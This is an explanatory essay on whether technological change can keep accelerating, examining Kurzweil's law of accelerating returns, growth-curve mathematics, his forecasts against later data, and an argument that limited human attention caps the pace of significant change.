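# Can technological change keep speeding up without limit? Kurzweil's accelerating returns and the limits of attention

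## What it means for change to speed up

Accelerating change is the idea that technology advances at a rising pace, so each decade brings more new technology than the last. The idea is more than a century old. Its best-known advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues that technology keeps improving the means of making technology. Some critics argue that a change matters only once people have noticed it and adjusted to it, and that people have limited time to do so. Whether the pace can keep rising depends first on what "pace" means, because a machine can improve enormously while people's lives change little.

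Computer chips are the usual example of technological change speeding up. Under Moore's law, a rule of thumb, computing speed and capacity double every 18 months. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, counts 33 such doublings over about fifty years, a gain of roughly ten-billion-fold. The American historian Henry Adams recalled in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904) that before he was six he had seen four "impossibilities" become real: the ocean steamer, the railway, the electric telegraph and the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph. News had mostly travelled at the speed of a horse or a ship, and the telegraph ended that within a few years, though none of the four inventions had improved ten-billion-fold. By contrast, the latest doubling of a chip's speed may only let its owner open a web page slightly sooner.

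### Four measures of speed

"Technological change" is a loose phrase. Godin (2015), in *Technological Change*, traces it to arguments about unemployment in the 1930s and finds two broad meanings: a change in the methods of industrial production and the spread of an invention through society. It helps to separate four measures when asking whether technological change is accelerating.

Technical performance is what a device can do, measured for example in calculations per second or horsepower. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, found that performance improved at a nearly constant rate until the 1830s and at a much higher rate afterwards. Kurzweil's argument relies on this measure. The Open University's *Technology, innovation and management* course limits his claim of exponential growth to some indicators of performance, especially computer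 speed.

A second measure is the number of important inventions per decade or century. Somebody has to decide which inventions are important, and counting every patent will give a different curve from counting only inventions like the railway.

Speed of adoption is the time an invention takes to go from first use to general use. The National Academies' slide set *Technological Rates of Change* puts the typical turnover of a technical system at 20 to 70 years. Gadgets and appliances can take less than ten years, while infrastructure and settlements can take more than 70 to 100. Bigger and more important systems turn over more slowly. The slides call acceleration "more myth than reality". On this account, much of what looks fast is small novelty in maturing markets or relies on existing networks, as mobile phones did.

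The fourth measure is change as people experience it: how different their days become and how hard they find it to keep up. It is the least exact measure, but most talk of acceleration is about it. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank sceptical of such talk, points out that Adams stood before a huge dynamo at the Paris exhibition of 1900 and felt his "historical neck broken by the sudden irruption of forces totally new". ITIF attributes this to a "New Century Fever" and treats present-day claims of acceleration as a new surge of it. The comparison shows that feeling overwhelmed by change is weak evidence that change is speeding up now. Adams's feeling had some basis, though, because by Lienhard's measure performance had begun to improve faster during his lifetime.

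Any of these can accelerate while another does not. Suppose the performance of a machine doubles every 18 months, and factories replace their machines every 15 years. Each new machine then performs about a thousand times better than the one it replaces, but factories still replace their machines only six or seven times a century. A village can also change very rapidly without any new invention, as when it gets a road, electricity and telephones in a single decade.

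Even a steady exponential in performance need not feel like acceleration. In a comment on Felten's post, Kevin Kenny argued that people mostly perceive proportions rather than absolute amounts. A clerk needed perhaps a minute for a ledger entry, an adding machine cut that to a couple of seconds, and a punched-card tabulator cut it to about ten milliseconds. Those were huge differences, but nobody can tell when a machine that already does billions of operations per second gains another hundred. If Kenny is right, constant percentage growth feels the same at every point on the curve.

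Whether technological change is accelerating can be answered once the measure is named, though there may be four different answers depending on the measure. Knowledge Problem's *Economist Debate on Technological Progress* goes too far in concluding that the question is not helpful because digital technology spreads in smaller and more scattered steps than steam power did.

### Four curves

Let A be the quantity being measured, A₀ its starting value, t the time in years, and k a constant that sets how fast A grows. The derivative dA/dt is how much A is gaining per year at a given moment.

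| Curve | Rate of change | Level after t years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dA/dt = k | A = A₀ + kt | Equal steps for ever |
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | A = A₀e^(kt) | No ceiling, but finite at every date |
| Hyperbolic | dA/dt = kA² | A = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t) | Infinite at the date t = 1/(kA₀) |
| S-curve (logistic) | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) | A = K / (1 + ((K − A₀)/A₀)e^(−kt)) | Levels off at the ceiling K |

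Linear growth never speeds up. Exponential growth adds a fixed share of the current total each year, so the doubling time stays the same. In Felten's example, an economy that grows at 3 percent a year doubles about every 23 years.

Hyperbolic growth is different in kind, because the percentage rate rises as A gets bigger. The table shows the simplest version, with A squared. Any power of A above 1 also makes A infinite at a finite date, as Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build their successors. Doubling times shrink as that date approaches. If it is 100 years away in the squared version, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5.

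Felten doubted that much in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano replied in a comment that human population had done so over the long run, with growth rates climbing from about 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. In the best-known attempt to extend that record, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* (1960) that population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Their equation gives a larger population a higher percentage growth rate. A lecturer at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute says that this is not generally true of living organisms, but that it fits the data.

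According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the formula was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but real growth began to fall behind it around 1993, as birth rates dropped. The date it predicted has now passed. The formula had fit two thousand years of data well and then made successful forecasts for decades, but this did not show that the curve would continue.

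The S-curve creates a similar difficulty for anyone reading a chart. When A is at 1 percent of its ceiling, its percentage growth rate under the logistic formula is still 99 percent of the exponential's. Ordinary noise will hide a gap that small. The early data therefore cannot show whether a ceiling exists, and people who expect one need another reason to expect it.

Whether a technology is speeding up also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo rating scale, but Ord points out that Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential when expressed as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Growth to infinity depends less on the scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that rises without bound also rises without bound. But it can still be an artefact of the measure chosen. If a machine becomes perfectly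 reliable, the average time between its failures goes to infinity, even though its success rate has only risen to 100 percent.

### Rates that double and gaps that halve

"The rate of progress doubles every ten years" and "the gap between breakthroughs halves each time" have very different consequences, even though they sound like the same claim.

One way change can speed up is for its rate to keep doubling, as Kurzweil claimed in 2001. Suppose a society starts out producing one important invention per decade, and the rate doubles every ten years. After a century the rate is 1,024 times higher, or about a hundred inventions a year. After two centuries it is about a hundred thousand a year, and after a thousand years the yearly figure is thirty digits long. That is absurd as a forecast, but the formula still gives a finite value for every date, however remote.

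Now suppose that each invention halves the wait for the next. The waits are 10 years, 5 years, 2.5 years and so on, and their sum is

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 / (1 − ½) = 20 years.

The tenth wait lasts about a week, the twentieth about ten minutes, and the thirtieth a little over half a second. The pattern would require infinitely many inventions by the end of year 20 and is undefined after that, so it must break before then.

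The two cases differ in what triggers each halving of the wait between inventions. In the doubling case, waits halve once a decade, however many inventions the decade contained. In the halving case, every invention halves the wait again, so the halvings themselves come faster and faster. Under the doubling rate, the wait after the nth invention shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually passes any number, so an endless series of inventions would take unlimited time. Ord shows that if the waits shrink only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, the whole series fits into a finite time.

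Only the doubling rate can continue "without limit", because it has no ceiling and no final date. The halving gaps have no ceiling either, but they must end by a fixed date, as must all hyperbolic growth. Some growth is faster than exponential and still has no end date. In Ord's example, dA/dt = A log A, A is an exponential of an exponential. ITIF's *Is Technological Change Speeding Up?* (2013) dismissed the claim that innovation is accelerating exponentially as "utter nonsense" to anyone who understands exponents, but the arithmetic alone does not show that. Exponential growth is mathematically coherent, and the doubt is over whether anything in the world can sustain it for long.

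Ord describes a serious proposal with halving gaps, a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which artificial researchers run on the computers they are improving. Each doubling of computer speed doubles the researchers' speed and halves the time to the next doubling, so infinitely many doublings, taking 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, would fit into 4 years. Ord objects that every improvement takes some minimum time to design, build and test, and that any fixed minimum, however short, prevents infinitely many improvements in a finite time. In the example of the inventions, a minimum wait of one month would take effect at the eighth wait, shortly before year 20, and inventions would then arrive at a steady twelve a year. The count would no longer accelerate, but performance would keep growing exponentially if each invention still improved it by a fixed percentage.

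### Attention as the scarce resource

Some minimum times come from physics or engineering, and others may come from how long people need to take in something new. The standard starting point for thinking about the second kind is *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), a talk by Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. It addressed how to organise an office or a government when information is plentiful. In the central passage, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), Simon observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat lettuce. Information likewise consumes the attention of the people who receive it, and so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

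The recipient therefore bears most of the cost of information. Simon told friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, counting the hours they spent reading it. The result usually alarmed them, though not enough to make them cancel. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes another of Simon's cases. A foreign office's teletype machines fell behind whenever world events were lively, so it replaced them with much faster line printers. The new printers did not increase the capacity to act on dispatches, and apparently nobody had asked whether the officials receiving them, up to the foreign minister, could read any faster.

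Paying attention involves more than reading. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who responded to Simon's talk, divided attention into a series of steps: recognising that something deserves notice, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. People can recognise in an afternoon that a new technology deserves notice and still take years to learn from the result of their response.

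Simon was discussing information inside organisations and did not claim that a society can absorb only so many inventions a year. The argument for a cap on significant changes extends his observation and has to be defended separately. Simon also thought good design could ease the shortage of attention. A computer or a new department reduces the load on everyone else if it takes in more information than it gives out, or in his words, "listens and thinks more than it speaks". So in Simon's account attention is scarce, but the amount of change that a given amount of attention can handle is not fixed.

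### Adams and von Neumann

Adams had worried about both the acceleration and the minds that had to follow it. *A Law of Acceleration* uses coal as its measure. World output doubled about once a decade from 1840 to 1900, and over the same sixty years the power that people got from each ton rose three- or fourfold. As a check, Adams took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905, halved it once per decade, and arrived at 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He had no such figures for earlier centuries and cheerfully said so. He thought theory could assume a doubling time of fifty years or twenty-five, since the period mattered little once the acceleration was accepted.

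Adams then moved from horsepower to the human mind. He wrote that the average mind had already given way by 1850, and that if complexity kept doubling every ten years, even mathematicians would soon follow. Another generation at that pace "would require a new social mind". Coal statistics are evidence of technical performance and cannot support these claims about experience. Adams himself added that the mind had always managed to react so far, and that nothing yet proved it would fail.

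In a 1909 essay, reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams tried to date the process. He gave the mechanical age 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, and made each later phase last the square root of the one before. An electric phase would last about seventeen and a half years and an "ethereal" phase about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical age lasted a century longer, thought would reach that limit in about 2025. But the rule gives different results in different units. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which would make the electric phase five years long instead of about seventeen.

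The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed to be leading towards what Ulam called an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. Ulam wrote only one sentence on the subject, without an equation or date, so it is unclear whether von Neumann had a true hyperbola in mind or only a striking image. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later applied the word to machine intelligence, and Kurzweil made it famous.

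Von Neumann's 1955 article in Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology?*, is more guarded. It argues that in the first half of the century the accelerating industrial revolution had run into an absolute limit on its margin of safety, though not on technological progress itself. He did see a limit on how much one person could follow. Ulam reports that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, regretted that no one could any longer know more than a third of pure mathematics in any depth.

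## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil took the idea that Ulam had recorded in one sentence and gave it a mechanism, data and equations. He was an inventor of reading machines and speech recognition software. In *The Singularity*, an interview from about 2001, he said that most inventors fail because the market is not ready for their inventions when they finish, so he began to chart how fast technologies improve. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the resulting theory at length. His data there are about technical performance, his best-known figure is about the overall rate of invention, and many of his forecasts are about how people will live. The evidence is good for his claims about performance, thin for those about the rate of invention, and so far poor for his forecasts about daily life.

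### Tools, money and new methods

Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He thinks both speed up because each stage produces better methods for producing the next. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives the example of computer design. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers used computers that filled in many details of the next generation's design, and automated factories built the machines. If yearly improvement is proportional to the power of the tools, progress is exponential.

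This loop strengthens as computing becomes more cost-effective, because firms then spend more on improving it. In the 1940s the computer industry was a handful of projects. By the time of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil's best-known book, the industry's revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year, and research budgets had grown with it. Kurzweil therefore expects what he calls "double exponential" growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially.

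Kurzweil accepts that no single method, or "paradigm", can improve for ever. His usual example of a paradigm is making computers faster by shrinking the transistors on a flat chip. Each paradigm follows an S-curve, and as it nears its ceiling, researchers and investors look for a replacement. Kurzweil writes that in the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. By around 1960, transistors already had a strong niche in portable radios. In his account, long-run exponential growth consists of a series of S-curves.

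A chain of S-curves is exponential only under certain conditions, though. Suppose every paradigm lasts 20 years and improves performance about a thousandfold. Performance then doubles every two years for as long as the chain continues. If the next paradigm offers only a hundredfold improvement, or arrives ten years late, growth slows. Kurzweil explains why people will search hard for a replacement, but not why they must always find a big enough one in time. His evidence for that is historical, since computing had already switched paradigms four times by 2001.

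A common objection is that exponential growth runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits that reach a new habitat. Kurzweil replies that technological evolution draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is the accumulated stock of methods, which grows as the process goes on. The other is the variety in the surroundings, which for technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. His reply works better for the stock of methods than for ingenuity and markets, because the people who have the ideas and buy the products have limited time each day.

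### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, he plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 in constant dollars would buy. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth gives a straight line, but his points curved upwards.

| Period | Time for speed per dollar to double | Growth per year |
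|---|---|---|
| 1910–1950 | Three years | 26% |
| 1950–1966 | Two years | 41% |
| Around 2000 | One year | 100% |

The machines belong to five paradigms: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. The strongest part of Kurzweil's case is that growth continued through four complete changes of hardware, so it did not depend on any one technology.

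In the LessWrong post *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, the reviewer suspects Kurzweil of cherry-picking and argues that plenty of technologies have broken his law. One reader replied that the charge is much less useful without specific cases. One such case is the clock speed of microprocessors, which Kurzweil (2005) included in a long list of exponential trends in his public talk *Kurzweil's Law*. Clock speeds nearly stopped rising at about that time because faster chips overheated. Computing power per dollar kept growing because manufacturers could put several processors on one chip. So a narrow measure of performance can stall while a broader one keeps improving.

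Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would be the next paradigm. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he still places the transistor's successor in the future. The growth since 2001 therefore does not yet show that a new paradigm will be ready when the transistor reaches its limits.

### The equations

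Kurzweil put a simple model of computing into the 2001 essay and a cleaner version into *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be computing power per unit of cost, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. The letters c₁ to c₄ are constants. He starts with two assumptions:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Computing power is proportional to knowledge, W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, where c₁ and c₂ are the constants of proportionality. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge, which is ordinary exponential growth.

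But the doubling time of the 49 machines was shrinking. Kurzweil therefore added N, the resources that go into computation, and assumed that N grows exponentially too:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The solution is now an exponential whose exponent is itself an exponential:

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t))

The solution in Kurzweil's 2001 essay simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², so the growth rate rises linearly rather than exponentially. The 2005 version gives the double exponential that he had described in words.

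The double exponential comes entirely from the assumption about N. Kurzweil says that success attracts money, but in his equations spending grows at the fixed rate c₄ regardless of V or W. If spending levels off, growth becomes ordinary exponential growth. Spending on computing also cannot grow faster than the economy forever. If it starts at 2 percent of the economy and grows by 10 percent a year while the economy grows by 3 percent, it equals the whole economy after about sixty years. Kurzweil would answer that better computing makes the economy grow faster too. His second level of growth would then depend on cheap computing having large effects outside the computer industry.

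The assumption that V is proportional to W matters just as much. Kurzweil calls it conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modeled this multiplication by setting V = e^W. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, this gives a regular Moore's law. If computers do all the work, then dW/dt = e^W. Starting from W = 0, the solution is W = −ln(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. Whether the feedback loop stays finite at every date or reaches infinity at a fixed one therefore depends on how knowledge turns into speed, which nobody has measured.

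Kurzweil considers equations of this kind in the appendix and rejects them. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and he thinks the data fit a double exponential. He also derives a double exponential from a second equation, dW/dt = W + W ln W, where the extra term stands for a network effect. Doubling the size of the internet does not double its value to each user, so he takes the value of a network of n users to be n log n. Bob Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, had proposed n², and a squared term would have produced a singularity. Even a power slightly above 1 is enough to produce one. In Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to itself raised to the power 1.1 becomes infinite at t = 10. With a power of 1.01, it does so at t = 100. Historical data are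 far too rough to distinguish a power of 1.01 from a power of 1.

Kurzweil's equations also assume that new knowledge improves computers at once. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time needed to complete such a loop the generation time and argues that modellers have neglected it. If Kurzweil's model includes a fixed delay, such as two years to turn a discovery into machines on sale, the growth rate of W eventually rises only linearly, even if spending grows exponentially for ever. Progress still speeds up, but W no longer grows double-exponentially.

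### A doubling every sixteen months

Kurzweil fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data and printed it in both 2001 and 2005, so later figures can test it. It gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

Under this formula, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to just over fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023. Computing power per dollar should have risen about 221,000-fold between 2005 and 2023.

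By Kurzweil's own figures in the 2024 book, it rose about 11,200-fold and doubles roughly every sixteen months. Few other products have come close to that growth, but it is a twentieth of what the formula implied, and the doubling time is longer than the one year he reported in 2001. His description of the chart has changed accordingly. In 2001 he stressed that the points did not form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but in 2024 he calls the trend "a roughly straight line" on such a scale.

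The newer data still show some acceleration. A dollar in 2023 bought about 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959, which implies an average doubling time of about 20 months before 2005 and 16 months after. The formula gives 18 and 12 months for the same periods. A lack of money probably doesn't explain the shortfall, at least in AI, where corporate investment grew thirteenfold in the decade to 2022. Improvements may have become harder to find, which Kurzweil's model does not account for.

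Because the curve is so steep, a twentyfold shortfall amounts to a delay of about four years. The delay grows if the doubling time stops shrinking. Under the formula, $1,000 will buy the computing power of all human brains in about 2049. Starting from the formula's value for 2005, then applying the actual growth to 2023 and a steady doubling every sixteen months after that, moves the date to the mid-2070s. Kurzweil nevertheless writes that the world has "kept on schedule" for the Singularity, his name for the time when people merge with AI and vastly expand their intelligence. He still expects it around 2045.

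Kurzweil also stands by his 1999 forecast that AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029, but he has narrowed the law itself. In 2001 he applied it to every evolutionary process, including all of technology. In 2024 he says that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. This narrower claim is much easier to defend. In the 2024 book he predicts that people's intelligence will grow a millionfold by 2045, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying a billionfold.

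### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil claims that the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The claim is about the overall rate of technical progress, not just computers. He calls this the paradigm shift rate and says it doubles about every ten years.

Kurzweil thinks people miss that progress is accelerating because any short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so they project the current pace forward. His favourite example is the Human Genome Project. In 1990, after a year spent sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome, sceptics expected the rest to take a century or more. But if output doubles each year, the work takes a little over 13 years, and the project did finish slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. The example works well because the task had a fixed size and a clear unit, the number of DNA letters,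 both of which "progress" as a whole lacks.

The 20,000 figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. The table sets the rate in 2000 at one year of progress per year.

| Method | Progress in the first 25 years | Progress in the century |
|---|---|---|
| Rate doubles every 10 years, each decade counted at its opening rate | 50 years | 10,230 years |
| Rate doubles every 10 years, growing continuously | 67 years | 14,760 years |
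| Rate doubles every 10 years, each decade counted at its closing rate | 100 years | 20,460 years |
| Rate doubles every 12 years, growing continuously | 56 years | 5,570 years |
| Rate doubles every 8 years, growing continuously | 89 years | 66,800 years |

Kurzweil's published numbers match a calculation that counts each decade at the rate of progress reached only on its last day, which overstates the total. He predicts a century of progress in the first 25 years, and in his 2005 talk he put the next 90 years at 10,000 years of progress and the next 100 at 20,000. With continuous growth, the first century's worth of progress takes 30 years instead of 25.

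That correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the doubling time. Kurzweil says the rate doubles "approximately" every decade, but doubling every twelve years would give a total of under 6,000 years, and doubling every eight would give nearly 67,000. Half of the total also comes in the 2090s. If the rate kept doubling until 2050 and then stayed constant, the century would contain about 2,000 years of progress. So "20,000 years" means only that the total will be very large if the doubling lasts the whole century.

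His figures for the past are imprecise as well. In 2001 he credited the twentieth century with 25 years of progress, but the 2005 book gives 20. The figure of 20 again comes from counting each decade at its closing rate, while continuous growth gives about 14. Taken literally, the rule also contradicts his own history. If paradigm shifts take half as long each decade, a shift that took three years in 2000 would have taken about 3,000 years in 1900. Yet Kurzweil writes that by 1000 AD a shift took only a century or two. The doubling time must have been much longer in the past, and he says that the acceleration is itself accelerating. But if the doubling time is still shrinking, a fixed one is wrong for the twenty-first century too.

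Some critics overstate the acceleration that Kurzweil predicts. His rate of progress doubles once a decade, so successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the series never ends. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that the next twenty years' worth of progress will take fourteen years and the twenty after that only seven. Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, treats these two figures as the start of a series and finds that it soon becomes absurd. If the times kept halving, the series would indeed end in 2028.

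The larger problem is that nobody can measure the paradigm shift rate. Kurzweil argues that it is accelerating by charting milestones from the origin of life to the web, but the physicist Theodore Modis, whose list he used, thinks such milestones fit an S-curve, which eventually levels off.

### Very fast, but finite

*Machines of Loving Grace* uses the word "Singularity" in its mathematical sense and applies it to the rate of progress. Kurzweil makes a weaker claim. He wrote in 2001 that growth rates will stay finite, and that growth will only look like a mathematical discontinuity to people today because it is so steep. In 2024 he calls the word a metaphor for the inability of people today to comprehend the change. He is much bolder in claiming that the change will happen, and wrote in 2001 that people would have to repeal capitalism and every trace of economic competition to stop it.

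Kurzweil also accepts that exponential growth will end. Matter and energy can support only so much computation, and in 2001 he expected this to become an issue within a couple of centuries. He considers the limits remote, since a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain. But exponential growth would reach a ceiling a trillion times above the present level in only forty doublings, which would take 53 years at sixteen months each.

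In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argues that the law holds until intelligence has nearly "saturated" the matter and energy in Earth's neighbourhood, after which intelligence spreads outward. If nothing travels faster than light, the volume within reach then grows at most with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes. Kurzweil hopes for a way round the speed of light but admits that this is highly speculative. He therefore thinks change cannot speed up without limit, although he puts the limit far beyond any civilisation people would recognise as their own.

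Kurzweil argues that a civilisation that invents computers should fill its surroundings with intelligence within a few centuries and then expand at close to the speed of light. Astronomers have found no sign of such a civilisation, so he infers that humans are probably the first. The lack of evidence is equally compatible with technological growth that usually levels off.

Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", the point where growth turns explosive, is misleading because an exponential curve has no such point. The curve looks the same everywhere once the chart is rescaled, and the apparent bend moves with the last date plotted. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that productivity was just reaching the steep part of its curve. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach the knee, and in 2024 he dated the sharp steepening to the early 2020s.

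### From cheaper computing to changed lives

The weakest step in Kurzweil's argument is the inference from cheaper computing to faster change in life as a whole. W in his equations is knowledge of how to build computers, and no term connects it to medicine, housing or how people spend their days. But he made forecasts about these wider effects that were specific enough to check.

In 2001 Kurzweil expected the economy's underlying growth rate to keep doubling about every decade. Starting from the 3.5 percent a year that US policymakers then considered safe, that gives 7 percent in 2011 and 14 percent in 2021. US growth averaged about 2 percent over those two decades. Kurzweil had argued that official statistics understate progress because they miss improvements in quality. The economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils estimated that existing goods were getting better by 1.5 percent a year, while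 the official method allowed for 0.5 percent. Adding the missing percentage point raises growth to about 3 percent, still far below 14 percent.

Kurzweil also forecast that within ten years life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year. In the United States, it rose by only about two years in total between 2001 and 2019, even though genome sequencing, an important medical tool, was rapidly becoming cheaper. According to Kurzweil, the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005, or roughly 33,000-fold.

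Kurzweil has also used weak evidence to claim wider effects. Kurzweil (2008), in *Expect exponential progress*, cites the World Bank as reporting that information technology had halved poverty in Asia in a decade, and adds that "at current rates" it would fall by another 90 percent in the next. At the current rate, it would fall by only another 50 percent. Many other things also changed in Asia during that decade, so the fall cannot simply be credited to information technology.

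Most projects include steps that faster computers do not shorten. If a new drug takes one year of computation and nine years of laboratory work and trials, a computer a million times faster saves just under a year. Kurzweil answered in the 2005 talk that information technology "is encompassing everything". If machines also design the experiments, run the laboratory and predict the results of trials, much of the other nine years can be cut too. The dispute is then over how many slow steps will remain.

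Kurzweil's record on AI is a reason to take that answer seriously. When he predicted human-level AI by 2029, many observers thought it would never come, and experts surveyed in 2018 still expected it around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus forecast on the site Metaculus matched his date, and it later moved to as early as 2026. He was far more accurate about what machines could do than about growth or lifespans. Two slow decades do not show that the wider effects will never come, because for most of that time no machine could take over the slow steps.

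Some of the slow steps, however, require people to learn about something new, decide whether to trust it and change their habits. At the 2005 talk, the host asked Kurzweil whether anything would or should stay slow as everything else sped up. After a long silence, he said that even meditation would get faster, though it might seem slow. He accepts that unenhanced humans will eventually be unable to keep up, but he expects people to solve this by merging with their machines.

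## The argument from finite attention

Kurzweil's critics can accept that computing power will keep doubling as he predicts and still deny that significant changes will keep arriving faster, because people have limited time to take them in. Here, a change is significant if it takes up at least a stated amount of human attention, and the pace of change is the number of significant changes per year.

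*Napsters, Macsters, and History Speeding Up*, an article in the German online magazine Telepolis, comes close to quantifying the worry. Suppose one person in six thousand starts something new on the internet each year, and one in a hundred of these ventures changes how an average person does something important, as the music-sharing service Napster did. With six billion people, that makes ten thousand significant novelties a year, which raises the article's question of how anyone would cope. Ten thousand a year is about 27 a day, or one every 53 minutes. The article mistakenly gives 300 a day, or one every five minutes, but even the correct rate is far more than anyone could learn to use.

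No single writer seems to have published the whole argument as premises and a conclusion. The version below is a reconstruction from several writers, none of whom endorses all of it.

### The absolute cap

1. A change is significant only if people spend at least *a* hours on it in total, noticing it, judging it and adapting to it.
2. Society can spend at most *A* hours a year on new things. This is its attention budget.
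3. An hour that goes to one change cannot also go to another.

If *N* is the number of significant changes per year, it follows that

N ≤ A/a.

If each of *N* significant changes takes at least *a* hours of attention, together they take at least *N* × *a* hours. That total cannot exceed *A*, so *N* cannot exceed *A*/*a*. Anyone who thinks significant changes can multiply without limit must therefore reject a premise or show that *A*/*a* can keep growing.

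Suppose a billion adults each give one hour a week to new things, so *A* is 52 billion hours a year. If a change requires ten hours from each of 100 million people, *a* is a billion hours and the cap is 52 changes a year. If one hour from each of ten million people is enough, the cap is 5,200.

Even a much higher cap would delay the limit by only decades. If significant changes start at one a year and double every decade, as Kurzweil says the rate of progress does, they reach 52 a year after 57 years and 5,200 after 123. Lowering the threshold for a significant change a hundredfold therefore delays the limit by only 66 years, and by less if more changes pass the lower threshold at the start. Population growth of 1 percent a year would delay the first of these dates by about ten years.

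People could also give more of their time to new things, but even if all eight billion people on Earth spent every waking hour on them, *A* would be only about 900 times larger than in the example, which is less than ten doublings. After that, each change would have to take less attention. To keep up with a doubling every decade, *a* would have to halve every decade, so a change that took ten hours of a person's time would have to take 35 seconds a century later. The absolute cap therefore depends on facts about people and their tools, and either could change.

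### The relative cap

Population and tools drop out if significance is a matter of shares. Suppose a change counts only if it holds at least a share *s* of all the attention that society gives to new things, for at least *d* years. At most 1/*s* changes can hold such a share at once, and each keeps its place for *d* years. Over the long run, then,

N ≤ 1/(s × d) per year.

If each significant change takes up 5 percent of the available attention, at most twenty can receive attention at a time. The limit is then ten changes a year if each needs attention for two years, or eighty a year if each needs it for three months.

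| Share of attention needed | For how long | Most changes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 years | 10 |
| 5% | 3 months | 80 |
| 1% | 2 years | 50 |
| 1% | 3 months | 400 |
| 0.1% | 1 month | 12,000 |

Doubling the population does not raise any of these limits, because it doubles the total and the size of a 5 percent share alike.

But this cap follows partly from the definition of significance. Similarly, arithmetic alone shows that at most twenty shareholders can each own 5 percent of a company. The relative cap would hold however intelligent people were. The open questions are whether significance depends on shares, and how small *s* and *d* can become.

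For many changes, share of attention is the wrong measure of importance. A vaccine that saves a million lives matters just as much if twenty other vaccines arrive in the same year. The measure makes more sense when a change needs a common response. A parliament has a limited number of sitting days, so a bill on one new technology takes time from bills on the others.

A commenter in *Is technological change accelerating?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposed measuring the share of the world's economic activity that uses technology 5, 50, 500 or 5,000 years old. This measure has a similar built-in limit, because no share can pass 100 percent. Once everything ran on technology less than five years old, that share could not rise, even if most technology was soon less than a month old. The commenter also noted that the shares would be hard to assign. A genetically modified tomato may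 carry a barcode and travel by air, but farming is more than 5,000 years old, and tomatoes have been grown in much of the world for only about 500 years.

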